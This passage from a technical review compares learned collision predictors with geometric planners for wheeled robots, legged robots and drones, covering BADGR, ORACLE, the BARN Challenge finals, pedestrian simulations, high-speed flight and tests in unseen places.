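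| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Plain sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight** | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.14 | | |
| **Arc A** | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.84 |
| **Arc B** | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.40 | 0.57 |

Arc B is more likely to end in a collision (90% against 60%) but has the lower cost. That ranking is sensible for a drone that makes about 20 decisions a second, because the drone has time to turn away from the wall but perhaps not from the door frame.

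BADGR adds the collision risk and the progress towards the goal into one reward. Nguyen and colleagues separate the two, objecting that the goal can otherwise outweigh safety, as it did in the example with a 12% risk. ORACLE discards every candidate whose cost exceeds the lowest cost by more than a fixed margin, then takes the remaining candidate closest to the goal direction. With a margin of 0.2 and only arcs A and B to choose from, it discards A and flies B. If there is also an arc through the middle of the doorway, with a collision probability of 0.01 at every step and a cost of 0.02, it discards both A and B.

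The limit depends on the best candidate, so at least one sequence always passes. Even if all 64 sequences lead into a wall, the published procedure sends the drone along one of them. To make the drone stop in that case, a designer has to add an absolute limit.

### Predicting where the robot will end up

A geometric check simulates each path with a fixed motion model, which assumes that the robot follows its commands exactly. Suppose a robot is told to drive at 1 m/s and turn at 0.2 radians per second for five seconds, but on loose ground it turns at only 0.15 radians per second. It ends up 0.6 m from where the model puts it, a distance equal to two thirds of the width of the 0.9 m doorway, so the check has tested the wrong strip of floor.

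BADGR and ORACLE avoid this problem because their labels record what happened after a command was sent, including any slipping. Roth and colleagues' network predicts the motion itself. For each candidate, it outputs a four-legged robot's position and heading at ten moments over the next five seconds, and the risk that the robot will have failed by then.

The inputs are a height map of the surrounding ground and half a second of readings from the robot's body, including its speed, tilt, joint angles and speeds, and the latest joint commands. The body readings provide information about the ground that the map lacks. For example, a robot whose legs have been slipping is probably about to slip again. On flat ground, removing the body readings raised the average position error after five seconds from 0.14 m to 1.22 m. Removing the height map roughly doubled the error on average across all types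 of terrain.

The network predicts a correction to each commanded speed, and the program adds up the corrected speeds to get the path. If the command is 1 m/s on stairs and the network predicts a correction of −0.4 m/s, the predicted speed is 0.6 m/s. The network therefore has to learn only the deviations from a fixed model, which assumes that the robot moves at the commanded speed. On simulated flat ground, the corrections reduced the average position error after five seconds from 0.32 m to 0.13 m. Among walls and pillars, the reduction was larger, from 1.33 m to 0.28 m, because the fixed model's predicted path can go straight through a wall.

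In the training data, a robot that fails stays where it failed, so the predicted positions for a candidate action sequence that leads into a wall stop getting closer to the goal. The position output alone therefore captures much of the collision prediction. When Roth and colleagues removed the failure risk from the planner's score, the success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points among simple obstacles and 4.6 among stairs and ramps.

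Training alternated between collecting data and updating the network. In each of 15 rounds, 10,000 simulated robots produced 80,000 examples, first with random commands and later partly with commands from the planner that used the network. The planner's commands differ from random ones, so the network needs examples of both. Training took about eight hours on one graphics card. It has to be repeated for each type of robot and each gait, because a robot trained to walk quietly cannot climb some obstacles that it could climb with a sturdier gait.

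The simulator models rigid ground well but not snow or tall grass, so Roth and colleagues continued the training with recordings from a real robot. This reduced the position error on those surfaces by about a third. An operator had steered the robot safely, so the recordings contain no collisions and the network learned about failure only from simulation.

### Predictors for an ordinary camera

BADGR and LaND predicted the probabilities of yes-or-no events directly from colour images. The newer network by Sharma and colleagues first estimates depth, then predicts a clearance. Its forerunner, *MonoMPC* (2025), did this from a single image.

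The November 2026 network takes 21 images from the past two seconds, turns each into 300 estimated points on a floor plan, and combines these points with a sequence of 50 commands for the next five seconds. In one example, the path passed 11.5 cm from an obstacle that had just left the camera's view. The new network classified the path as unsafe, while *MonoMPC* classified it as safe.

The network predicts a path's clearance as a bell curve. A path counts as unsafe if the robot's centre would come within 35 cm of an obstacle. If the predicted clearance is 60 cm with a standard deviation of 15 cm, the chance of falling below 35 cm is about 5%. With a standard deviation of 30 cm, it is about 20%. The planner uses a related measure that is easier to optimise and that also penalises a path more when the estimate is less certain, even if the expected clearance is the same.

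The spread can also cause false alarms, because a network can lower its training loss by making vague predictions. Sharma and colleagues countered this by adding one penalty for giving a safe path a high risk and another for giving an unsafe path a low risk, with the first weighted ten times as heavily. Nguyen and colleagues had put the extra weight on collisions.

The greatest practical change is in the labels. For each of 278,518 recorded scenes, a program simulated the robot moving through a LiDAR scan along the path it had driven and 50 alternatives, and recorded the smallest clearance on each. This produced more than 14 million labelled motions without crashing the robot, whereas BADGR's robot could label only the path it drove. But the new labels come from a geometric check with a fixed motion model, and the network learns to reproduce that check from camera images. It therefore can't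 learn about obstacles the LiDAR misses, slipping, or grass that gives way.

Some recent systems use a collision predictor to correct a command or an estimated route rather than to rank candidates. *Omni-IGN* (2026) describes a drone that reduces the view ahead to 16 distances and predicts the collision probability of the one command that its navigation policy proposes. If the probability is too high, the software changes the command in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the predicted probability fastest. Han, Kim and Kim (2026), in *DevGRU*, predict a collision from a single depth image without a planned command, as Gandhi and colleagues did with colour images. This prediction cannot help the robot choose between left and right, but the robot uses it as a signal that its estimated route has drifted and needs correcting.

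### What training requires

Kahn and colleagues assume that a robot using BADGR can learn only about events it has experienced and can measure with its own sensors, and that it is acceptable for those events to happen. Crashes are acceptable for a toy car or a drone with a cheap hull, but not for a heavy hospital robot. Most alternatives to real crashes avoid the damage by changing what counts as a collision, which also changes what the network can learn.

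| What counts as a collision | Where it was used | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| **The motion sensor registers an impact** | Gandhi and colleagues, GCG, BADGR off-road | Contact too gentle to register, such as pushing a light object along |
| **The LiDAR measures something close by** | BADGR in urban areas | Objects that the LiDAR misses |
| **A person takes over** | LaND | Whether the robot would really have hit something |
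| **The simulated robot crashes or falls** | Nguyen and colleagues, Roth and colleagues | Anything that the simulator models badly, such as soft vegetation |
| **A simulated path comes too close to a scanned point** | Sharma and colleagues | Objects that the LiDAR misses, and anything that moves after the scan |

The choice of training examples matters as well as their labels. Random driving produces many collisions that a sensible planner would avoid, but few of the subtle ones it would cause. Han and colleagues therefore trained a navigation policy on safe drives, let it drive in the same buildings, and recorded the collisions it caused. This gave them about 10,000 examples of that policy failing, alongside 10,000 safe ones. Gandhi and colleagues had also used their first network to steer later flights, so that the drone crashed only where the network was wrong. However, each improved version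 fails in new places, so someone has to collect those failures too.

Examples of collisions with people are the hardest to collect, because nobody will let a robot run into pedestrians. Kahn and colleagues tested BADGR only in places without moving people or cars. They expect that recordings from busier places would be biased, because people react to the robot's actions. If pedestrians step aside for a robot that drives at random, the recordings will contain many drives straight towards a person and hardly any collisions, and a network trained on them could learn that driving at people is safe.

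## What do direct comparisons show?

In direct trials, learned systems did better on tall grass, on stairs and in fast flight with a depth camera, while geometric planners did better in narrow passages and cluttered rooms. Most of these trials measure how often a robot reaches its goal without hitting anything. A robot that stops in front of harmless grass therefore counts as a failure, just like one that hits a tree, so a higher success rate does not always mean fewer collisions.

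### Pavement, grass and stairs

Kahn and colleagues tested BADGR against a LiDAR-based policy on the same small outdoor robot. In an urban area, the robot made five runs with each method from each of five starting points to a goal given only as a GPS position. They also had the robot drive straight at the goal without avoiding anything, to show how many obstacles lay in the way.

| Method | Reached the goal | Average bumpiness of the ride |
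|---|---|---|
| **BADGR** | 25 of 25 | 8.7 |
| **BADGR without its bumpiness penalty** | 25 of 25 | 15.0 |
| **LiDAR policy** | 25 of 25 | 13.3 |
| **Straight at the goal** | 5 of 25 | not reported |

BADGR and the LiDAR policy tied on collisions, but 25 runs are too few to show that they are equally safe. A method that fails in one run out of nine has about a 5% chance of completing 25 runs in a row. A tie was also likely because BADGR's network had learned from LiDAR-produced labels in urban areas.

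BADGR had a smoother ride than the LiDAR policy because a bumpiness penalty steered it onto paved paths and away from the grass. Without the penalty, BADGR's ride was slightly rougher than the LiDAR policy's. The LiDAR policy had no such penalty, and a flat scan above the ground doesn't measure the surface under the wheels.

The off-road trial again used five starting points with five runs each. A run ended when the robot hit something, got stuck or reached the goal. Kahn and colleagues report that the LiDAR policy almost never crashed or got stuck, but sometimes did not move at all because it classified the surrounding grass as a wall. BADGR almost always reached the goal and was on average 1.2 times as fast. The LiDAR policy therefore raised more false alarms, but Kahn and colleagues give no counts, so it is unclear which method crashed less often.

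The LiDAR policy was also a weak baseline for geometric planning. It reacted to distances in a single horizontal plane and had no full mapping system, whereas many geometric systems also measure height. But Kahn and colleagues argue that even perfect 3D measurements would not be enough, because shape does not reliably show how ground behaves. Tall grass, for example, has a rougher shape than gravel but is smoother to drive over.

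Roth and colleagues used a stronger geometric baseline for their four-legged robot, a traversability map, in which hand-written rules turn a height map into a score for how easily the robot can cross each cell. They tested the map, their own learned predictor and an earlier learned predictor in simulation with the same planner. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal.

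| Method of checking paths | Walls, pillars and mazes | Stairs and ramps |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned predictor using a height map** | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| **Hand-designed traversability map** | 82.5% | 33.1% |
| **Earlier learned predictor using a flat LiDAR scan** | 78.3% | 48.8% |

Among walls and pillars, the hand-designed map did nearly as well as the best network. Each method must have had at least 120 runs to produce these percentages. If each had exactly 120, the two differ by only seven runs, which could be due to chance. The gap of 41 percentage points on stairs and ramps is far too large to be due to chance.

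The map failed there because it gave stairs the robot could climb low scores, in the same range as ramps that were too steep. No single threshold can separate the two, so a designer would have to adjust the rules for each type of obstacle. The map's failed runs on stairs and ramps covered less ground than its successful ones but took longer, which is consistent with the robot standing in front of stairs it could have climbed. The earlier network had a similar problem because of its flat scan.

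Some of the learned predictor's advantage may come from predicting motion rather than from judging obstacles. The planner with the hand-designed map assumed that the robot always moves at the commanded speed, while the network predicted how far the robot would actually move. Even when its score left out failure risk, the learned system reached the goal in 69.2% of the runs on stairs and ramps, more than twice the rate of the planner with the hand-designed map. Testing that map with a better motion model would show how much of the gap comes from the map.

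The network detected only about 87% of collisions, both among walls and on stairs and ramps. Even with frequent replanning, about 12% of its runs among walls and 26% of those on stairs and ramps failed. Roth and colleagues also tested the network on a real robot that walked a long outdoor route, but they did not test the other two methods there.

### Narrow passages

Researchers who compare their own method with someone else's have little reason to tune the other method well. A contest avoids this problem because every team tunes its own system. The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge, held every year since 2022, gives all teams the same small wheeled robot with a 2D LiDAR scanner and a top speed of 2 m/s. The robot must cross a dense field of fixed obstacles with only a few centimetres to spare. Teams may use any method, learned or classical (without machine learning).

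Teams first qualify in simulation, on 50 courses they have not seen before, with ten runs on each. A run that ends in a collision or does not reach the goal scores 0. Any other run scores

score = shortest possible time / actual time

where the shortest possible time assumes top speed all the way. The actual time counts as at least twice the shortest possible time, so the best possible score is 0.5. Xiao and colleagues report that the 2026 winner, the IN2BOT team from the Beijing Institute of Technology, averaged 0.4975. Since no run can earn more than 0.5, the team's software can have failed in at most two of 500 runs.

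Classical planning was much less reliable on the three real courses, which the organisers built from cardboard boxes in a Vienna conference centre. IN2BOT won the final with 7 successes out of 9, and the other three finalists had 5, 3 and 0. All four used classical planners, as all the finalists had in 2025.

| Year | Method of the winner | Counted successes of the four finalists, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
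| **2024** | Learned policy with a geometric safety check | 6, 5, 5, 0 |
| **2025** | Classical | 7, 3, 1, 1 |
| **2026** | Classical | 7, 5, 3, 0 |

The winners in 2022 and 2023 were classical too. The results do not show whether planners are improving, because the organisers change the courses every year and made the 2026 courses much harder.

Even 7 out of 9 overstates reliability, because only the best three runs on each course count. In 2026 each team had six attempts per course, or 18 in all. IN2BOT completed 7 of its 18. The runner-up, EW-Glab from Ewha Womans University, also completed 7, but five of those were on one course, where only three could count. Together, the four teams completed 17 of 72 attempts.

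Some of the failures had nothing to do with planning. EW-Glab failed every attempt on the third course, but wireless interference kept it from connecting to its robot for most of that session. The interference was worst when crowds gathered for a nearby robot race. IN2BOT had no interruptions on that course, so the interference may have determined the order of the top two teams.

The first attempts are a better guide to how the software would perform in a new place, because each team had to send its robot through the course once before adjusting any settings. In 2026, one of these 12 first attempts succeeded. Xiao and colleagues report that in 2025 the organisers initially allowed no adjustments on the first course. The RRSL team from Michigan Technological University completed all five of its runs there, though its robot brushed against boxes in two of them. The other three teams completed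 none, and the organisers then allowed adjustments again.

All these planners received direct distance measurements of stationary cardboard boxes, which is close to the ideal case for a geometric check. They still failed often because the clearance was so small. The contest robot is 43 cm wide, so in a 50 cm passage it has 3.5 cm to spare on each side, less than one cell of a typical 5 cm grid. An error of a few centimetres in the map, the position estimate or the steering is then enough to cause a collision. Even when IN2BOT succeeded, it took on average five times as long as a person steering the robot by remote control.

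The safety distance around obstacles is especially hard to set in such a place. UVA AMR, the University of Virginia's 2025 team, found it was one of the most critical settings. The robot clipped corners when the distance was too small, and stopped when it was too large because the planner found no way through. Some teams avoid part of the problem by checking motions directly against the laser scan instead of a grid, which introduces rounding errors.

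A learned policy won once, in 2024. According to Xiao and colleagues, the LiCS-KI team from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology trained a network to imitate the classical planner that had won in 2023, and added a geometric check that could override it. In simulation, the network scored higher than the planner it imitated. In the final, it completed all ten attempts on the first two courses in 27 to 40 seconds each, while the successful runs of the other teams there took 68 to 93 seconds. It then failed all five attempts on the third and hardest course. A classical planner based on the dynamic window approach completed three of five there, at about two minutes each. (That planner had done badly on the easier courses, possibly because of a software bug.)

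LiCS-KI returned in 2025 with a network trained by reinforcement learning. It came fourth in simulation but missed the final because a team member was ill. Its absence is part of the reason that all the finalists used classical methods.

Xiao and colleagues think that classical systems keep winning because such tight courses demand very precise driving. They describe these systems as more robust and as easier to explain, verify and debug, and they call people's ability to fine-tune them critical. Fine-tuning is especially valuable under the rules, which give a team 20 to 25 minutes on each course. That is long enough to change a safety distance and try again, but not to collect new data and retrain a network.

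The organisers expect learning to be more useful for robots that rely on cameras, drive off-road or move among people, and they do not claim that classical planning is better in general. BARN tests none of these conditions, since its robots have only a LiDAR and its obstacles stand still. In 2025 the organisers also ran the teams' software in a simulation with moving obstacles, but the results did not count towards the ranking. LiCS-KI's learned policy scored highest, at 0.1125, just ahead of a classical planner at 0.1042. No other team scored above 0.03. The organisers plan to leave moving obstacles out of future contests because so few teams work on them.

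### Rooms with moving people

*Safe Gap-based Planning in Dynamic Settings* (Asselmeier, Zaro and colleagues, 2025) compared four classical planners with four learned ones in simulation. Most of the learned planners were trained by reinforcement learning. The robot had to cross an empty room, a factory floor with scattered obstacles, or a hospital with small rooms and narrow corridors. In each setting, each planner made 25 runs without pedestrians and 25 runs with 15 simulated pedestrians. The robot and the pedestrians could move at up to 1 m/s. A run succeeded if the robot arrived within three minutes without touching anything.

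| Setting | Classical planners | Learned planners |
|---|---|---|
| **Empty room, no pedestrians** | 100% | 100% |
| **Empty room, 15 pedestrians** | 42% on average | 50% on average |
| **Factory, no pedestrians** | 80–96% | 8–92% |
| **Factory, 15 pedestrians** | 24–64% | 4–32% |

Each range runs from the worst planner in a group to the best. In the empty room with pedestrians, the learned planners led by eight runs in a hundred, which could be chance. The learned planners also differed greatly from one another. The best, LfLH, succeeded in 76% of its runs, more than any classical planner managed in the factory with pedestrians, while the worst, CADRL, succeeded in 24%.

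Asselmeier and colleagues point out that the empty room resembles the places where the learned planners were trained. In the factory, with its pillars and narrow gaps, most of them did much worse. RLCA and DRL-VO sometimes ran out of time because they could not get through narrow corridors or around tight corners, and they rarely backed up after a collision. In the hospital, DRL-VO turned only to the left, so it took a very long time to get around a simple right-hand corner. Asselmeier and colleagues shifted its range of turning speeds to compensate, with little success. CADRL almost stopped near walls, so they added a small constant forward speed whenever the way ahead was clear.

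They suggest that the learned planners did worse partly because they work from raw laser scans. The classical planners first combine the scans into a local map, which removes some noise and makes the obstacles easier to interpret. This is plausible, but the trial does not test it, because no planner ran both with and without a map. The best learned planner also scored 92% in the factory without pedestrians, so a network can handle such a place.

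No planner performed well enough around pedestrians for use in a real building. Even the best classical planner failed in 9 of its 25 runs in the factory. The classical planners could steer around people nearby, but often reacted too late when someone entered the area of the local map and walked straight towards the robot. The learned planners tended to stop in front of people, which is safe only if the people do not keep walking. Asselmeier and colleagues also measured how long the robot stayed within half a metre of a person during successful runs. In 90% of these runs, the time was under 3 seconds for three of the classical planners and under 4 seconds for three of the learned ones. So the learned planners were no better at keeping their distance from people, although researchers often expect them to be.

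The most successful planner in the factory with pedestrians was a third kind, which Asselmeier and colleagues developed themselves. It is a geometric planner that looks for gaps between obstacles in the laser scan instead of building a grid. It estimates how fast the two edges of each gap are moving and predicts whether the gap will close before the robot gets through. If a gap will close and then reopen, the robot can drive up to it, wait and continue.

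In a separate test under ideal conditions, the robot faced 10,000 random moving gaps, one at a time. It passed through 6,987 of them and had no collisions in any of the trials. The other gaps were out of reach at its top speed or closed too soon. In the factory with pedestrians, the planner's success rate was 84% on a robot that can move sideways. The rate fell to 36% on a robot that has to turn before it can change direction, because the planner still computed paths as if the robot could move sideways. This difference of 48 percentage points is larger than the difference between the best classical planner and the best learned one.

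Asselmeier and colleagues designed the winning planner, so their comparison between the classical and learned groups is more informative than their own planner's win over both. That comparison is still limited to these planners and to a simulator where pedestrians follow planned routes.

### Fast flight and processing delay

A robot moving at 1 m/s travels only 10 cm in a tenth of a second, so it hardly matters whether its software takes that long to register an obstacle. A drone at 10 m/s travels a metre in that time. The stopping-distance formula shows how much delay a robot can afford. If it first detects an obstacle at a distance R, flies at speed v and brakes with deceleration a, the longest delay that still lets it stop in time is

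longest delay = R/v − v/(2a)

The table assumes braking at 10 m/s². A distance of 3 m might apply to a branch that comes into view from behind a tree, 10 m to a small depth camera, and 70 m to a long-range LiDAR in the open.

| Speed | Obstacle first detected at 3 m | At 10 m | At 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 m/s** | 0.85 s | 3.2 s | 23 s |
| **5 m/s** | 0.35 s | 1.8 s | 14 s |
| **7 m/s** | 0.08 s | 1.1 s | 9.7 s |
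| **10 m/s** | cannot stop | 0.5 s | 6.5 s |
| **20 m/s** | cannot stop | cannot stop | 2.5 s |

A drone can often swerve when it cannot stop, so these limits are stricter than real flight requires. But they show why a planner that works well at 3 m/s can fail at 7 m/s with the same sensor. A map that needs three readings to mark an obstacle adds 0.13 seconds of delay if the camera takes 15 images a second. In the second column, a drone at 5 m/s can still stop in time with this added delay, but one at 7 m/s cannot.

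*Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) measured how speed affects three kinds of drone planner. The paper's own planner was a learned policy that used a depth image and the drone's motion to propose several short paths and score each one. It was trained in simulation to imitate a slow planner that had a complete 3D model of the surroundings. The second planner, FastPlanner, built a map from successive depth images. The third, a reactive planner, had no map and chose from a fixed set of motions using only the latest depth image. All three received the same depth measurements, so differences in sensing did not affect the comparison.

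Loquercio and colleagues compared a learned policy with two other planners in simulated forests, streets, ruins and narrow gaps. All three did about equally well at 3 m/s, but at 5 m/s neither of the other two completed every run without a crash. At 10 m/s, the learned policy still succeeded in 70% of runs on average. The researchers report that its failure rate was up to ten times lower than those of the other planners.

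They explain that a map filters out faulty depth readings by comparing several images, which takes time. The comparison takes longer in fast flight because successive images overlap less. The reactive planner has little delay, but one noisy image can cause it to make an error, and its fixed set of motions may not include the one required. The learned policy also uses only the latest image, but it was trained on images with realistic noise.

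Without further training, the learned policy then flew a real drone 56 times through forests, snowy mountainsides, ruins and a hangar. In forests and mountains, it never crashed at 3 or 5 m/s. It completed 8 of 10 flights at 7 m/s and 60% at 10 m/s. Both failures at 7 m/s happened because an obstacle came into view very late while the drone was turning fast, as in the 3 m column of the table. At 10 m/s, most failures were near openings less than a metre wide.

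In real flights, Loquercio and colleagues compared their learned policy directly with only one other system, a commercial drone that had to leave the hangar through a gap about 0.8 m wide. The commercial drone failed all three attempts, stopping in front of the gap twice and hitting the wall once. The learned policy got through in all six of its flights. The two tasks were not quite the same, however, because the commercial drone was following a running person and the researchers could not set its speed.

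Learned planners do not always compute faster than classical ones. In a simulated factory, Asselmeier and colleagues measured 593 decisions a second for one learned planner, 22 for another, and 6 to 201 for the classical planners. The learned policy on Loquercio's drone had a short delay because its network was small and used a single image.

Geometric planners have since flown much faster using a different sensor. *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes SUPER, a small drone that carries a lightweight 3D LiDAR and plans directly on the measured points. In real flights it exceeded 20 m/s while avoiding thin obstacles. heise online's *Chinese drone autonomously avoids obstacles at 72 km/h* describes the LiDAR as accurate to within a centimetre at about 70 m. According to the table, a drone flying at 20 m/s with that sensing range can tolerate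 a delay of 2.5 seconds, five times as long as a drone flying at 10 m/s with a 10 m range. A long-range sensor can therefore make up for a slower planner, at least where nothing blocks the view. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) states that SUPER can also fly at night, when an ordinary camera records little.

SUPER's planner also reduces the conflict between speed and caution in unseen space by planning two paths in each cycle. One may pass through space that the LiDAR has not yet measured, which lets the drone fly fast. The other stays within space known to be free, so the drone has a safe alternative if the fast path is blocked. Ren and colleagues report that this reduced the failure rate by a factor of 35.9 compared with other methods, at higher speed and with half the planning time.

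SUPER's drone and the one that flew the 2021 learned policy had different sensors, hardware and test locations, so these results do not show that SUPER's planner is better. Newer learned planners can also use range measurements, as in *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). To separate the planner's effect from the sensor's, researchers would have to fly a learned and a geometric planner on the same drone, with the same LiDAR, through the same forest.

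### What the results depend on

Of these influences, a difference in sensors is the easiest to mistake for a difference between methods. In the tall grass trial, BADGR used a camera and the geometric method used LiDAR, so the trial compared sensors as well as ways of predicting collisions. In the other main comparisons, the competing planners used the same kind of measurements, and neither approach won every time. The learned systems did better on stairs and in fast flight with noisy depth images, while the classical systems did better in the factory and in the last two BARN finals.

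Terrain and clearance explain much of this split. On stairs, the planner has to predict whether its robot can climb what lies ahead, which it cannot do from accurate distances alone. Among boxes and pillars, the robot cannot pass through anything the laser detects, so exact distances are almost all the planner needs. Training in other places does not help a network there if its predictions are off by a few centimetres. At higher speed, the planner that reacts sooner has an advantage, unless the sensor detects obstacles from far enough away that the delay does not matter.

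How well the baseline is tuned can change the result as much as any of these. Roth and colleagues had to reduce the weight of predicted risk tenfold for the earlier network, because otherwise it treated most paths near obstacles as dangerous and could not plan through narrow places. Geometric planners also need careful tuning. In *SUPER*, the web page for their drone's software, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn that the software has many settings, perhaps too many, and that users must adjust them carefully.

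BARN provides the clearest example of how the choice of classical planner can change the result. Of the six ready-made planners its organisers supply as starting points, the strongest is a learned one, LfLH. It scores 0.4354 in simulation, well ahead of the standard dynamic window approach, which on its own would suggest that learning is better in narrow passages. But the classical planner that IN2BOT built and tuned for the same task scored higher, at 0.4975.

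## What happens in places the robot has never seen?

A robot can meet three kinds of novelty. The layout may be new but its contents familiar, as in a second office with the same kinds of desks and doors. The place may contain an object or surface missing from the training data, such as a hammock or deep snow. Or the robot may have changed, for example if someone has moved its camera or installed the software on a wider machine. Some published tests change two of these at once, which makes their results hard to interpret.

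A geometric check works in most new layouts and around most new objects without adjustment, because it uses only distances. It marks a cell as occupied whether the laser beam hit a filing cabinet or an unfamiliar sculpture. The check needs a correct distance from the sensor, which may not return one for a glass wall, so glass is as dangerous in a familiar building as in a new one. Distance also doesn't show whether an object would give way, which is why tall grass stopped the LiDAR-based robot.

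Training fits a learned predictor's output to the training examples but doesn't constrain its output for an image unlike any of them. The predictor can still be right in a new layout, since door frames look much the same everywhere. For a new kind of object, the result depends on what the object resembles. If a hammock looks more like the open space behind it than like any obstacle in the training data, the predictor may give a path through it a low collision probability.

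*Successful but Unsafe* tested how well two kinds of signal predicted contact at positions where nothing had yet blocked the robot. A signal computed from depth measurements had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.85. Signals from the learned policies' own outputs scored 0.48 to 0.65, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### BADGR in a new area

Kahn and colleagues trained BADGR on data from one area and then sent the robot to a goal in another. They compared this model with two others that also used three hours of data from the new area.

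| Training data | Result in the new area |
|---|---|
| **Original area only** | Collided on every trial |
| **New area only (three hours)** | Drove farther before colliding, but still failed on most trials |
| **Both** | Reached the goal on every trial |

The three hours alone were not enough, so the network must have learned something in the original area that was useful in the new one. Kahn and colleagues expect a robot to need less local data as it trains in more areas, but they did not test this. They don't give the number of trials.

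Anyone who wanted the same improvement in a new building would have to let the robot collect its own collisions there.

Kahn and colleagues also tested a model trained on all 42 hours of data. It drove successfully through three other places that were new to it, ranging from a forest to a group of urban buildings. But they show only an example route for each place and give no failure counts, so these demonstrations show that BADGR can work in a new place but not how reliably. This model may have done better because the 42 hours covered more varied ground than the data from a single area, but the three places may also have been easier or more like the training areas. The trials in the new area are stronger evidence because the models compared there differed only in their training data.

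### New obstacles and a wrong speed

Nguyen and colleagues tested their drone's predictor, ORACLE, in two simulated environments. One had obstacles from the training data and gave the drone its exact speed. The other had new obstacles, and the drone's speed estimate was 1 m/s too low. Each flight lasted up to 100 seconds, with a commanded speed of 1.25 m/s.

| | Network alone | With an allowance for uncertainty |
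|---|---|---|
| **Familiar obstacles, exact speed** | 0 of 20 flights collided | 0 of 20 |
| **New obstacles, wrong speed** | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

To allow for uncertainty, the software evaluates each candidate 25 times, pairing each of five slightly different values for the drone's motion with each of five versions of the network, which have different parts switched off. If the results differ, the software gives the candidate a worse score. The drone flew for about 126 seconds per collision with this allowance, compared with 26 seconds without it.

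These flights don't show how much harm the new obstacles did, because the wrong speed alone could have caused many of the collisions. A drone flying at 1.25 m/s covers 25 cm in 0.2 seconds, but at the estimated 0.25 m/s it would cover only 5 cm, so the network would greatly overestimate the drone's room to turn. To separate the two causes, Nguyen and colleagues would have had to give the network the exact speed among new obstacles and the wrong speed among familiar ones.

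Nguyen and colleagues' real flights suggest that new obstacles alone need not be disastrous. The drone flew through corridors containing types of obstacle that were not in its training data. It then flew 110 m through a narrow, dark mine near Trondheim in Norway, where both the depth images and the speed estimates were poor. There it avoided a fence that it could have mistaken for an opening, which the researchers attribute to training on simulated obstacles with holes. Still, 110 m is too short a distance to show that collisions are rare. Even a drone that hit something every 37 m on average would have about a 5% chance of flying that far without a collision.

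### From simulation to the real world

ORACLE's network had trained only on simulated images before these flights. Training in simulation for real flights is easier with depth images than with colour images, because a box 2 m away appears in a depth image as a patch of pixels with the value 2, whether the box is real or simulated. Its appearance in a colour image depends on its paint, the lighting and the camera's exposure, all of which a simulator has to reproduce or vary.

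Real depth cameras have faults of their own, but engineers can imitate or filter out the main ones. Roth and colleagues trained their four-legged robot's network on simulated height maps with imitated faults. They shifted the heights by up to 10 cm, removed patches of the map, and worked out which cells the robot's cameras could not have seen. On rigid ground, the network could then predict the real robot's paths without real training data.

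In *RVN-Bench*, Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how well training on simulated colour images works in new places, both simulated and real. They trained a version of the NoMaD policy on 828 hours of driving in simulated homes built from scans of real ones. It had 31 collisions per kilometre in simulated homes that were not in the training data, and 196 per kilometre on a real robot in an office and a house.

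Besides the images, a difference in robot size may have contributed to this sixfold increase. The simulated robot was a cylinder 36 cm across. The real one was a Jackal, the model Kahn and colleagues used, and is 43 cm wide and 51 cm long. A policy that learned to steer the narrower robot may steer the wider one too close to furniture.

Real recordings helped the robot reach its goals more than they helped it avoid collisions. The table compares the same policy trained on three sets of data, with 20 test runs for each.

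| Training data | Runs that reached the first goal | Average distance between collisions |
|---|---|---|
| **54 hours of real driving** | 6 of 20 | 4.5 m |
| **828 hours of simulated driving** | 12 of 20 | 5.1 m |
| **Both** | 15 of 20 | 5.2 m |

The reduction in collisions that Lee and colleagues call substantial amounts to 70 cm more driving between impacts, and with so few runs it could be chance.

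A simulator also has to reproduce how the ground behaves, but Roth and colleagues' simulator could not do this for snow or tall grass. After further training on real recordings, the network's average position error in new recordings from similar places fell by 34% in the forest, 31% in snow and 30% on pavement. Pavement is rigid and should have been easy to simulate, so the real data must have done more than introduce new surfaces. Roth and colleagues think the robot's abrupt movements in the pavement recordings explain the improvement there.

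These figures measure how well the network predicts the robot's position, not how well it predicts collisions. They also don't show that the network can handle a new surface, because its training now included forest and snow. Roth and colleagues say they don't generally expect the network to work outside its training conditions, and they name spiral staircases, caves, ice and deep mud as places where it may fail.

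### Tests in unseen places

New layouts alone don't necessarily cause more collisions if the training data cover enough different layouts. Lee and colleagues trained several policies in 800 simulated homes and tested them in 100 others. On average, the share of runs that reached the first goal was only about 1.5% lower in the new homes. One policy, trained by trial and error on colour images, had 9.2 collisions per kilometre in the training homes and 8.7 in the final 50 test homes.

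Giving the network distances made far more difference. With depth estimated from the same camera, collisions in the test homes fell from 8.7 to 3.6 per kilometre, and with exact depth from the simulator they fell to 1.8. A network can therefore learn to use distances in a way that carries over to homes it has never seen, but even with exact depth it hit something about every 550 m.

Policies for real robots have trained in far fewer places. In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) ran five ready-made policies without further training. In a straight corridor less than 4 m long, GNM and ViNT had no collisions in three runs each, while NoMaD collided in all three. On a 28 m loop through an office, ViNT collided in 1 of 10 runs, NoMaD in 2, GNM in 5 and a newer policy, NaviBridger, in 9. They hit door frames, desks, chairs and pillars, all common in offices,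 so unusual objects can't explain these collisions. Guerrier and colleagues blame the lack of explicit geometric reasoning and too few examples of collisions and recoveries in the training data.

In a snowy car park, the policies had trouble recognising where they were. On a 19 m route, GNM ended on average 1.1 m from the goal. ViNT and NoMaD ended about 10 m away because they often registered arrival too early.

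Dezons, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal embodiment-aware navigation transformer*, tested a policy called ViLiNT that combines colour images with a 3D LiDAR. It proposes several paths, predicts the clearance along each, and picks one with enough room. They compared it with NoMaD, a camera-only policy that they had trained further on their own data. A real rover had to reach goals 30 m away behind fields of unfamiliar obstacles. ViLiNT succeeded in 85% of runs and NoMaD in 15%. They don't state the number of runs, and because the two systems differ in both sensors and policy, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adding LiDAR.

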